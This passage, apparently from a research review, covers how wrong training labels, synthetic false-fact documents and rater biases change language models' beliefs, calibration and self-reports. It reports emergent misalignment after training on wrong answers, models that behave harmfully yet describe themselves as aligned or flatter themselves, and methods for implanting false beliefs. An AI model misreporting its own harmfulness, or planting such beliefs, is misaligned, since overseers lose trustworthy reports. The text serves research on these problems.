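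- For multiple choice, they listed the correct answer alongside one wrong answer from each level and recorded the probability of each option's letter. They rotated the options so that position could not affect the result.
- With a truthfulness probe, they measured how well the model's activations separated correct answers from wrong ones, as an AUROC.

Before fine-tuning, the more wrong an answer was, the more clearly both the multiple-choice probabilities and the probe separated it from the correct one. After fine-tuning, the model's open answers were about as wrong as the ones it had trained on, but its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the correct option. However, the more wrong the training answers were, the less the probe could distinguish equally wrong answers from correct ones.

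General damage to the model doesn't explain this. Scores on a broad knowledge test stayed close to the controls' scores, apart from modest losses on some trivia sets. Those losses did not grow as the taught answers became more wrong.

### Why the three measurements disagree

Open answers changed most, probably because they have the same form as the training examples. Fine-tuning directly raised the probability of a confident wrong sentence after a question.

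In the multiple-choice test, the options include the correct answer and the model only has to output a letter. The training data contained no lettered options, so training did not directly lower the probability of the correct one. The test questions were also new. The model had learned to answer arithmetic questions wrongly in general, but no training example had taught it a particular wrong answer to any of these questions, so no specific false belief competed with the correct option. The four-domain experiment is therefore better evidence of a learned habit of answering wrongly than of a large set of false beliefs, which makes the surviving preference for the truth less surprising.

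The fall in the probe's AUROC could have two causes. Fine-tuning may have made the model represent wrong answers more like true ones. Or it may have shifted the activations so that the direction the probe uses no longer separates true statements from false ones, even though the activations still contain that information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* showed that a probe can miss such information. The multiple-choice result favours the second explanation, because the model must have some information about which option is correct in order to prefer it. The result is not conclusive, since a model might use such information when comparing six options but not when processing a single statement.

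The model therefore "still knows" the correct answer in the limited sense that it can usually pick it from a list. This does not show that the model represents "Madrid" as false while writing it. None of the three measurements tests whether the model can verify its own answers or whether it is less confident when it is wrong. A user could perhaps expose the error by asking the question again as multiple choice, but only if the options included the correct answer.

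Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the disagreement an "internal inconsistency" and link it to misalignment. Models trained on wrong answers also gave harmful or unethical replies to unrelated questions. In arithmetic, the share of such replies rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. The proposed explanation is that asserting things the model represents as false makes it behave more like a dishonest character in general. If so, misalignment would be a sign that the model had kept some knowledge of the truth. However, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found slightly more misalignment in GPT-4o after training on subtly wrong advice than on obviously wrong advice. Their scoring excluded absurd replies, which were more common after training on obviously wrong advice.

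### One false fact taught in two ways

In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model one false claim at a time. They chose 12 facts that the model clearly represented as true before training, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum. For each fact, they generated two sets of answers stating the same false version.

For the "instructed-false" set, a prompt told the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, always basing its answers on a given false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. For the "immersive-false" set, the prompt described a world in which the claim was true, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this was true. The researchers again removed the prompts before training, so the fine-tuned model saw only answers written under one of them.

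A probe measured what remained of the original fact. The margin is the average probe score for true statements about the fact minus the average for false ones, divided by the spread of scores on unrelated text. A positive margin means the true statements still score higher on average.

All of the trained models stated the false version in their answers. After immersive training, most had a margin below zero, meaning the probe ranked the false version above the true one. Instructed training left more of the original representation in place. It also caused more misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. Among the instructed models, misalignment rose with the margin (the correlation was 0.96 on one of the two sets of test questions and 0.77 on the other).

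The researchers describe this as the same pattern as in the four-domain experiment, but misalignment rose there as the probe separated true from false less well, whereas here it rises as the probe separates them better. The "inconsistency" in the four domains was between the probe and the multiple-choice probabilities, while here it is between the probe and the model's stated answers. The tests also differ, since one used new questions and the other used statements about the fact that training had changed. The probe alone therefore can't measure what the model "still believes" in both experiments.

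Two models can give the same false answer but represent the claim differently, so a model's answers after training don't show whether it still represents the truth. All of this evidence comes from Qwen and Gemma models trained with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. More extensive training might erase more of what a model represents about the truth.

### False facts that resemble knowledge

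The immersive answers suggest that a false claim replaces the truth more fully when the training text gives it a coherent background. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already taken this idea much further in *Believe It or Not*. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if a false claim were true. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

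One model was trained on the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. It then used the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven and when reasoning about safety in commercial kitchens, and it usually failed to notice the error when asked to look for it. Telling the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, and should answer according to what they actually believed, reduced their agreement with the false claims only slightly. The models also generally failed to find the falsehood in a passage that repeated it. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering had no consistent effect.

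The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. As in the four-domain experiment, changing the task produced the correct answer.

Slocum and colleagues then used two kinds of probe. One was an ordinary truthfulness probe, trained on general knowledge, which they applied to the implanted claims. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, it mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. This seems to show that the training had replaced one belief with another.

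However, the same probe gave similar results when the researchers put the false claim in a persuasive prompt without changing the model's weights. Those models readily stopped asserting the claim when challenged, so they had not lost the original fact. An ordinary probe may respond to what the model is currently treating as true, whether or not the model would keep asserting it when challenged. If a probe classifies a trained-in falsehood as true, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the truth.

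The stricter "adversarial" probe tested whether any direction in the activations could expose the implanted falsehoods. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The implanted true facts were a control, because without them the probe could have succeeded just by detecting which statements came from synthetic documents.

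This probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its pretraining data ends) and three of the five about conceivable events before it. These were the most plausible claims, and little or nothing in the pretraining data contradicted them. How well a model still represents the truth after false training seems to depend largely on how firmly it represented that truth beforehand.

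Even a successful adversarial probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. Slocum and colleagues examined the features behind one such probe and found that some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how ordinary a text seemed. The synthetic documents used to teach the model the claim contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

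### False facts supplied in the prompt

If a prompt can mislead ordinary probes, a better test would look for signs that the model internally represents a prompted claim as false. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide such a test. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating its false fact. They wanted a single model that would accept any claim in the tag, including claims absent from its training.

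A response counted as a success if it acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new claims, the success rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The model thus learned to accept false claims in general, including ones it had never seen.

Researchers used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make more likely, to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared while the model processed its answer. In the original model, a false claim in the tag produced many more of these words than an empty prompt did. In the fine-tuned model, a false claim produced about as many as a true one. A model trained on documents about one false claim likewise produced few of these words for that claim,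 but still produced them for other false claims.

The original model would not normally write an answer based on the false claim, so for this comparison the researchers had it process text written by the fine-tuned model. Some of the falsity words might therefore reflect unfamiliar text instead of the claim, although readings taken from the prompt alone gave similar results. The lens can also show only that this particular sign of disbelief is missing. The fine-tuned model abandoned the false claim more often when repeatedly challenged than models trained on documents about a single fact did, which suggests that it accepted the claim less deeply than the lens readings imply.

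Sutradhar and Roger also tried reinforcement learning, which raised the success rate further. They rewarded the model for acting on the claim without ever naming the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. They caution that this reward is nearly the same as their measure of belief, so the model may have learned only to avoid mentioning where a claim came from, without coming to believe it.

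To test for damage beyond the taught claim, models were also asked whether various things were real or fictional, using 24 real entities and sets of famous fictional and newly invented ones. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to separate the real from the invented, even on topics those documents never covered. The model trained to accept claims in a tag kept most of this ability.

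### Correct answers that the model does not know

The adversarial probe was worst at detecting false claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model had no information against these claims, but it would have had none supporting the true versions either. A correct label might therefore do similar harm if it states a fact the model doesn't know, so checking labels for accuracy might not be enough to protect self-knowledge.

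Suppose the training data pairs a question about an obscure village with the correct county, which the model has never learned. Fine-tuning still raises the probability of that answer. The model can reduce its loss by memorizing the county, but this helps with only one question. It can also learn to answer questions about obscure villages with a specific, confident county name. This reduces the loss on many examples and carries over to villages the model knows nothing about. By this argument, accurate labels can teach a model to assert things it doesn't know.

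Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, made the idea precise. If the model cannot tell unfamiliar questions apart in any useful way, the best it can do is give them all the same prediction, which they call an intelligent "blind guess":

P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the label of each one, and L is the training loss. With cross-entropy loss, P_unf is the frequency of each response among those examples, for the same reason that a classifier learns the frequencies of noisy labels. The prediction is that a fine-tuned model will fall back on this distribution when given a new unfamiliar question.

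The experiments used Llama 2 7B. In one, on multiple-choice questions, familiar training examples were labelled A, B, C and D equally often, while unfamiliar ones were labelled only B or C, half each. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. In another, on trivia, unfamiliar examples were labelled "I don't know", and the model gave this reply more often as questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were placed on examples at random, the model still gave that reply, but no more often for unfamiliar questions than for familiar ones. The number of "I don't know" labels therefore mattered less than whether they were on questions the model could not answer.

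The same held for reinforcement learning with rewards of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained on them when abstaining scored 0.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how fine-tuning a model on new facts affects what it already knows. They sorted factual questions by how often Google's PaLM 2-S answered them correctly under many different prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never produced it. They then fine-tuned the model on correctly labeled datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

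The model fitted the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, just as networks fit mislabelled photographs late in training. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance on held-out questions, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had fitted few of them. When they trained the model on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before was 95.6% at the early stopping point, but fell to 55.8% once it had fitted all the examples.

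One of their experiments bears directly on self-knowledge, which accuracy alone doesn't measure. In a dataset that was half unknown facts, they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the model trained on the original labels got 43.0% of all questions right. These percentages cover different sets of questions, so counts are more informative. Out of 100 questions, the original training gave 43 right answers and 57 wrong ones. The relabelled training gave about 36 right and 22 wrong, with 41 left unanswered. Relabelling therefore removed about 7 right answers and about 35 wrong ones, so the model was declining mostly where it would have been wrong. It learned to do this from labels that were, strictly speaking, less informative than the correct answers they replaced.

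### A habit of answering, or lost facts?

More recent work has questioned whether over-assertion causes the errors. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the 2024 result with newer open models. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training data contained only known facts.

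They then tested whether a learned habit of answering or interference between similar facts better explained the loss of accuracy. They taught the model which country each invented place belonged to. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model could not have known either kind, so a general habit of asserting unsupported answers should have done equal damage in both cases. After a million facts, accuracy on known facts had fallen 39 points with the realistic names and at most 4 with the identifiers. Names that mixed real pieces with random ones caused intermediate losses.

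Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each place has an internal vector k, and the network stores a link from this vector to a country. When the network learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" as the answer for Milan changes by:

η × A × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

Here η is the learning rate, A depends only on the answers involved, and the last term measures how much the two places' vectors overlap. These changes add up when the model is trained on many similar places. The model loses the fact that Milan is in Italy when a wrong country's score exceeds that of "Italy", so the facts most at risk are those where the correct answer has the smallest lead.

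This is good evidence about why models lose facts they had learned, but weaker evidence against the original argument, which is mainly about whether models make up answers to questions they could never answer correctly. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy on known facts, so a model could do well on their test and still invent an answer to every unfamiliar question. The random identifiers may also be so unlike ordinary names that any behavior learned from them would not carry over to normal questions. Interference and over-assertion could easily both occur. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, a result that fits either account.

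Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to testing over-assertion. They broke ordinary human-written answers to a wide range of requests into individual claims. They counted a claim as known if the Qwen3-4B base model could recall it when asked in several different ways. They then trained the model on versions of the answers in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known. Every version had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals among 2,079 examples. Finally, they asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people.

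| Known claims in training answers | Refusals (of 500) | Share of claims supported | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The models refused at different rates even though their training data contained the same number of refusals. Kang and colleagues' argument probably explains why. When the other training answers contain only known claims, refusals are the main response attached to unfamiliar material, so the model learns to refuse when it lacks knowledge. But when the other answers also go beyond the model's knowledge, unfamiliar material mostly comes with confident assertions. Interference alone is a poor explanation for the difference, because it predicts more wrong answers but not fewer refusals. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset, and the training answers also differed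 somewhat in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the version with only known claims and 12.6 in the version with no known claims.

Xie and colleagues' comparison of training methods showed that imitating example answers does not always harm calibration. The effect seems to depend on which answers the model imitates. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) proposes weighting each training example by how well the model knows the fact in it. This kept accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning and made the model more likely to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge.

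In a separate test with questions about invented things, the model that Becker and colleagues trained on rewritten answers refused 79.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 50.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 67.7% to 62.6%, because it also refused more questions it could have answered.

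## Whether a model can report that its training made it worse

A model trained on wrong answers might fail to recognize a particular mistake, or fail to report that it now makes many mistakes. These are different abilities, just as a person can know that they spell badly and still not see which words they have misspelled.

Researchers call the ability to describe one's own learned tendencies "behavioural self-awareness". The standard demonstrations involve narrow habits. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose risky gambles and then asked about their predisposition. The models replied "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts another of their examples, in which a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". The training data contained examples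 of the habit but no descriptions of it. If models could also report damage that nobody intended, developers could learn how flawed labels had affected a model by asking it.

### Models that rated themselves more harmful

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned each on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 samples of insecure code. Both datasets cause "emergent misalignment", harmful behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training data. They then trained the same models on correct answers to the same trivia questions or on secure code.

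To measure harmfulness, they sampled ten answers to each of 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotypes or dangerous advice, had GPT-4.1 score them, and kept only the most harmful. For the self-assessment, they asked each model whether it was harmless or harmful, honest or dishonest, and so on. The questions came in four formats, including a choice between two words and a rating from 0 to 10. Both measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst. The table gives scores before training, after flawed data and after correct data.

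| Training data and model | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, average | 0.07 → 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.02 → 0.62 → 0.14 |
| Trivia, full size | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.64 → 0.00 |
| Trivia, mini | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.26 |
| Trivia, nano | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.06 → 0.63 → 0.17 |
| Code, average | 0.07 → 0.39 → 0.24 | 0.02 → 0.36 → 0.23 |
| Code, full size | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.08 |
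| Code, mini | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.31 |
| Code, nano | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.27 → 0.31 |

Across all 15 versions of the models, the self-ratings rose and fell with the behaviour on average, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Much of this agreement comes from the extremes, since the three original models score near zero on both measures and the three trained on wrong trivia score high. Among the other nine versions, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.2. The self-ratings therefore seem to predict behaviour poorly between the extremes, although nine models are few and leaving out extremes weakens most correlations.

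After retraining, the trivia models also rated their own harmfulness close to its original level (0.14), while their measured harmfulness was still 0.43. The two scales are not directly comparable, especially as the measured score counts only the worst of ten answers, so a model that is usually harmless could accurately rate itself as harmless and still score badly. The changes are easier to compare, and retraining undid about 80% of the rise in self-rated harmfulness but only 44% of the rise in measured harmfulness. The gap was widest in the smallest model, where the correct data repaired little of the damage but a developer relying on the self-rating would have concluded that it had repaired most of it.

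The trivia models had learned to answer short questions wrongly, which may be why their self-ratings moved so far in both directions. A model with this habit that still represents itself as harmless would answer "harmful" when asked which it is, and would appear self-aware. Retraining on correct answers would remove the habit and restore the self-rating, whatever happened to the rest of the model's behaviour. Control questions in the same format, with answers unrelated to harm, would help to test this explanation. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge the broader possibility that models learn to describe themselves as misaligned without introspection.

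### Harmful models that described themselves as aligned

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) later found much less agreement between behaviour and self-description. The study fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets: risky financial advice, bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice.

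In each of 150 trials, the model read descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned (behaving as its developers would want) and one clearly misaligned, and chose the one it resembled more. The finance, medical and sports models chose the misaligned system in 96–100% of trials, while the code, legal and security models never chose it. Yet when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each prompt, the legal model gave a harmful answer to 92% of prompts and the security model to 97%. The rate was 87–93% for the three models that chose the misaligned system and 65% for the code model.

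The forced choice exaggerates the contrast somewhat. On the graded self-assessment, the three models that chose the aligned description scored between 0.28 and 0.41, well above the original model's 0.04. But the same split appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, where the finance, sports and medical models chose the misaligned description 76–95% of the time and the other three did so 1–14% of the time.

The researchers also showed each model its own answer to a prompt beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The finance model picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless and only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. This is a test of output recognition, but a model could produce either pattern without recognizing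 its own writing, because every pair set a harmful answer against a harmless one. The model only had to prefer the kind of answer that matched its description of itself.

The insecure-code result seems to conflict with the finding that a model could state that its code was insecure, but the results may differ because the questions did. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained a related Qwen model on insecure code and asked it questions such as whether it wrote secure or insecure code. It acknowledged writing insecure code in 82–85% of its responses. A model might therefore report the behaviour that its training examples demonstrated but miss the wider harm that followed.

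### Access to internal states, or playing a character

One explanation for accurate self-reports is that models have some access to their own internal states. The best evidence for this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights, such as counting a flat's size twice as much as its location. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from general knowledge about AI systems.

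Self-ratings of harmfulness are weaker evidence, because a model could produce them by playing a character consistently. Weckauff and colleagues draw on the "persona selection model" of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, which holds that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and that later training selects among them. Training on harmful advice makes a malicious character more likely, and a model playing that character describes itself as malicious when asked, without needing any information about its internal states.

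This fits the finance, medical and sports models. The models that behave harmfully but call themselves aligned are harder to explain. A malicious character might lie about itself, but if the theory allows for both confession and denial, it can't predict which will happen. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description.

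The models' activations offer some support. They found one direction that separated harmful answers from harmless ones and another that separated self-reports of misalignment from those of alignment. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model, and a probe trained on one distinction did not reliably detect the other. Behaviour and self-description could therefore change independently. But the directions were just as close to perpendicular in the models whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour, so this cannot explain why the two groups differ. The activations also came from different tasks, which might be why the directions differed.

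Bozoukov and colleagues suggest how a model can report on itself accurately without any general ability to inspect itself. Building on work by Atticus Wang and others, they showed that adding a single fixed vector to a model's activations could reproduce almost all of the self-reports that fine-tuning had produced. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and using one in place of the other produced the relevant self-report only 10–22% of the time. They found no shared mechanism for self-awareness. Perhaps a vector that makes a model more likely to choose risky options also makes it more likely to say "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. The report would then be accurate because the behaviour and the description have a common cause, and it would fail whenever training changed the behaviour in some other way.

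Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, argue that this kind of training destabilizes the original character without installing a coherent new one. They asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave many distinct answers and often failed to name their real developer. All but one fell to about chance at telling their own summaries from Claude's. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still identified itself correctly in ordinary conversation, but became unstable when told to reply as a Python string. A question in ordinary prose may therefore miss a change that appears in settings closer to the training data. That could help explain the denials of Weckauff and colleagues' code model, but not those of their legal and security models, which were trained on advice.

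### Descriptions of AI systems in general

A model could also describe itself accurately by describing a typical AI assistant. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used a prediction test to distinguish this from self-knowledge. They measured rates of behaviour under different conditions, such as how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each of many academic subjects, and then asked the models to predict these rates. The study covered nine behavioural evaluations and nine models, including three frontier models run both with and without reasoning.

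When models were given only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they were given the exact test items. But predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated better with a model's behaviour, at 0.28, as did the average of other models' predictions about themselves, at 0.35. Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of smaller models. The one consistent effect of asking about the model itself was a more flattering answer. Without the test items, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

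These results are compatible with the large shifts in GPT-4.1's self-ratings. Blandfort and Pawar mostly tested ordinary released models and asked where each was more or less likely to misbehave, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues changed their models drastically and asked for an overall rating. Together, the studies suggest another explanation for why some models behaved harmfully but called themselves aligned. Models may describe a typical, well-behaved assistant by default, and some fine-tuning may change their behaviour without changing that default answer.

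In practice, most damage from fine-tuning is unintended. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models that others had published, many of them built for purposes unrelated to safety. They measured how each model's compliance with harmful requests had changed, then asked the model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither. When asked directly, the models answered correctly only 13–32% of the time, no better than guessing at random among the three options.

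### Training models to report on themselves

A model that answers direct questions poorly might lack the information, or it might have the information but not use it in its answer. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They gave hundreds of models known habits, and trained one small set of added parameters, an "introspection adapter", to make them all describe those habits. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) had introduced a similar method on a smaller scale.

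Without the adapter, Qwen3 models described their habits correctly less than 10% of the time. With it, the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest of the three tested, did so 77.3% of the time for habits that the adapter had not been trained on. Even adding a single fixed vector at one layer more than doubled the rate. A change that small is unlikely to have taught the model much about each habit, so the information was probably already there. However, the adapter often made models report habits they did not have, usually ones from its training set, so a report obtained this way justifies investigation but does not prove a fault.

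Yoshida and colleagues applied the same idea to unintended side effects. Adapters raised accuracy to 44–73%, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 44–65%. On new models and new categories of harm, their improved adapter beat that baseline by about eight percentage points for Qwen3 and one for Gemma 3. Ordinary classifiers applied to the models' activations did about as well as the adapters in several tests. So the activations contain some information about unintended changes, but a trained classifier can extract it without the model reporting on itself.

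Training can also improve a model's predictions about its own behaviour without giving it privileged access to itself. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three families of models on such predictions, including how likely they were to answer a given question correctly. All three improved overall. But when models predicted each other's behaviour, a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model could. The models had apparently learned general patterns in how language models behave.

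A further difficulty is that training a model on records of its behaviour can change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models this way and found that their self-descriptions partly matched the models as they were before the fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues checked for a similar problem by periodically remeasuring the model's behaviour during training. They found no significant benefit over using the original measurements, possibly because their training changed the models less. A self-report learned from old records still needs to be checked against the current model.

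### From general tendencies to particular mistakes

An accurate report of a general tendency can warn developers that something went wrong in training and let users know to be careful. But it applies equally to every answer, so users can't tell from it which answers to check. A model that correctly reported its overall accuracy, and gave that figure as its confidence in every answer, would be like the constant model from the discussion of calibration.

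Reports about narrower subjects could help more. A model that could identify law as a weak subject could lower its confidence in legal answers only. However, in Blandfort and Pawar's evaluation of accuracy by academic subject, models' predictions of their own accuracy had a correlation of only 0.43 with their actual accuracy, even when they were shown the exact questions. Their predictions for AI agents in general did nearly as well, at 0.40. Other models' actual accuracy was a much better predictor, at 0.83, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects. A model could therefore use general difficulty to flag many ordinary mistakes, but not to detect that flawed labels have made it unreliable on questions that are easy for other models.

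A model that gives a false general report about itself may still recognize particular errors. It may call itself accurate and still choose the correct option from a list, as models trained on wrong answers often did. To test judgments of individual answers, Weckauff and colleagues had each model predict how harmful a judge would find its response to a prompt, on a scale from 1 to 5, once before answering and again after seeing its answer. The models overestimated the harm of their harmless answers and underestimated the harm of their harmful ones, which would also happen if they mostly guessed near the middle of the scale. Seeing the answer improved their predictions only modestly. The models that had correctly identified themselves as misaligned made the same errors as those that had called themselves aligned.

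## How errors in human preferences reach a model's confidence

RLHF labels are harder to check than a training answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, because each label records only that a person chose one answer over another. These choices are rarely about confidence directly, but thousands of them can change how sure a model sounds. A rater's error affects the reward model's scores, and then the language model that trains on those scores.

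### From a rater's choice to a model's probabilities

The reward model gives each answer a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects scores to choices. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is a logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. A gap of 2.20 in A's favor raises it to 90%, and a gap of 4.60 raises it to 99%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20.

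Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, restate the ideal balance between high rewards and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, a solution that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. For two answers to the same prompt, it implies:

odds of A against B after training = odds before training × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. The same solution underlies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Real training only approximates the solution, but the formula shows how an error in the reward gap affects the model's probabilities.

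### Random flips shrink the gaps

If raters accidentally record the wrong choice in a share η of comparisons, the label-noise formula for classifiers gives an observed preference of (1 − η)p + η(1 − p), where p is the true preference for A over B. With 20% of choices flipped, a true preference of 0.90 becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74, and the learned reward gap falls from 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. A still scores higher than B at any flip rate below one half. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows the same shift in the gap that DPO learns.

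Label flips shrink large score gaps the most. A true preference of 0.99 appears as 0.794, so its gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35, which is close to the 1.05 for a true preference of 0.90. The flips also make the gaps inconsistent with one another. If raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model puts the gap between A and C at 4.39. After the flips, the two smaller gaps add up to 2.09, but the choices between A and C imply a gap of only 1.34. No three scores can match all three gaps, so training finds the closest fit. If raters compare every pair equally often, that fit still ranks the answers in the right order.

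With β = 1, a reward gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 9, and a gap of 1.05 multiplies them by 2.8. Random flips therefore keep the language model closer to where it started, much as a stronger penalty for drifting would. This wastes feedback, but it gives no particular reason to expect overconfidence.

### A shared taste for confident wording does not average out

Suppose an answer could end with either "I'm certain of this" or "I'm not sure about this", and neither ending is more appropriate. Unbiased raters choose each ending half the time, and random flips leave that 50% unchanged. But if raters choose the confident ending 60% of the time, the learned reward gap between the endings is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. More comparisons only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise, because the errors all favor the confident ending.

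Training can greatly magnify this preference. Suppose the language model originally used the two endings equally often. With β = 1, it would use the confident ending 60% of the time after training, the same rate at which raters would choose it. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model uses the confident ending 98% of the time. Since the bonus is the same for right and wrong answers, nearly all of them end up with the same confident wording, which is little help in identifying the wrong ones.

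Raters' preference for confident answers can also reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose that 60% of careful raters would prefer a correct, hedged answer to a wrong, confident one. If the confident tone changes 30% of those choices and no choices change in the other direction, the hedged answer wins only 42% of comparisons. The reward gap between the hedged answer and the confident one becomes −0.32 instead of 0.41. If 30% of choices in both directions were flipped at random, the hedged answer would still win 54% of comparisons. Qu and colleagues' general formula covers both cases because it allows error rates to differ between the two directions and to vary between examples.

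### How often raters are wrong, and whether they err together

A preference label is a mistake if it favours an answer that is worse by the standard the rater was supposed to apply. If two people disagree because one likes short explanations and the other likes long ones, neither has made a mistake. The Bradley-Terry model can represent such a split accurately, since a 60–40 preference means a gap of 0.41 between the two answers' scores. Choosing the more confident answer can reflect either taste or a mistake. One rater may know the facts and enjoy a decisive tone, while another may take the tone as evidence that the answer is right.

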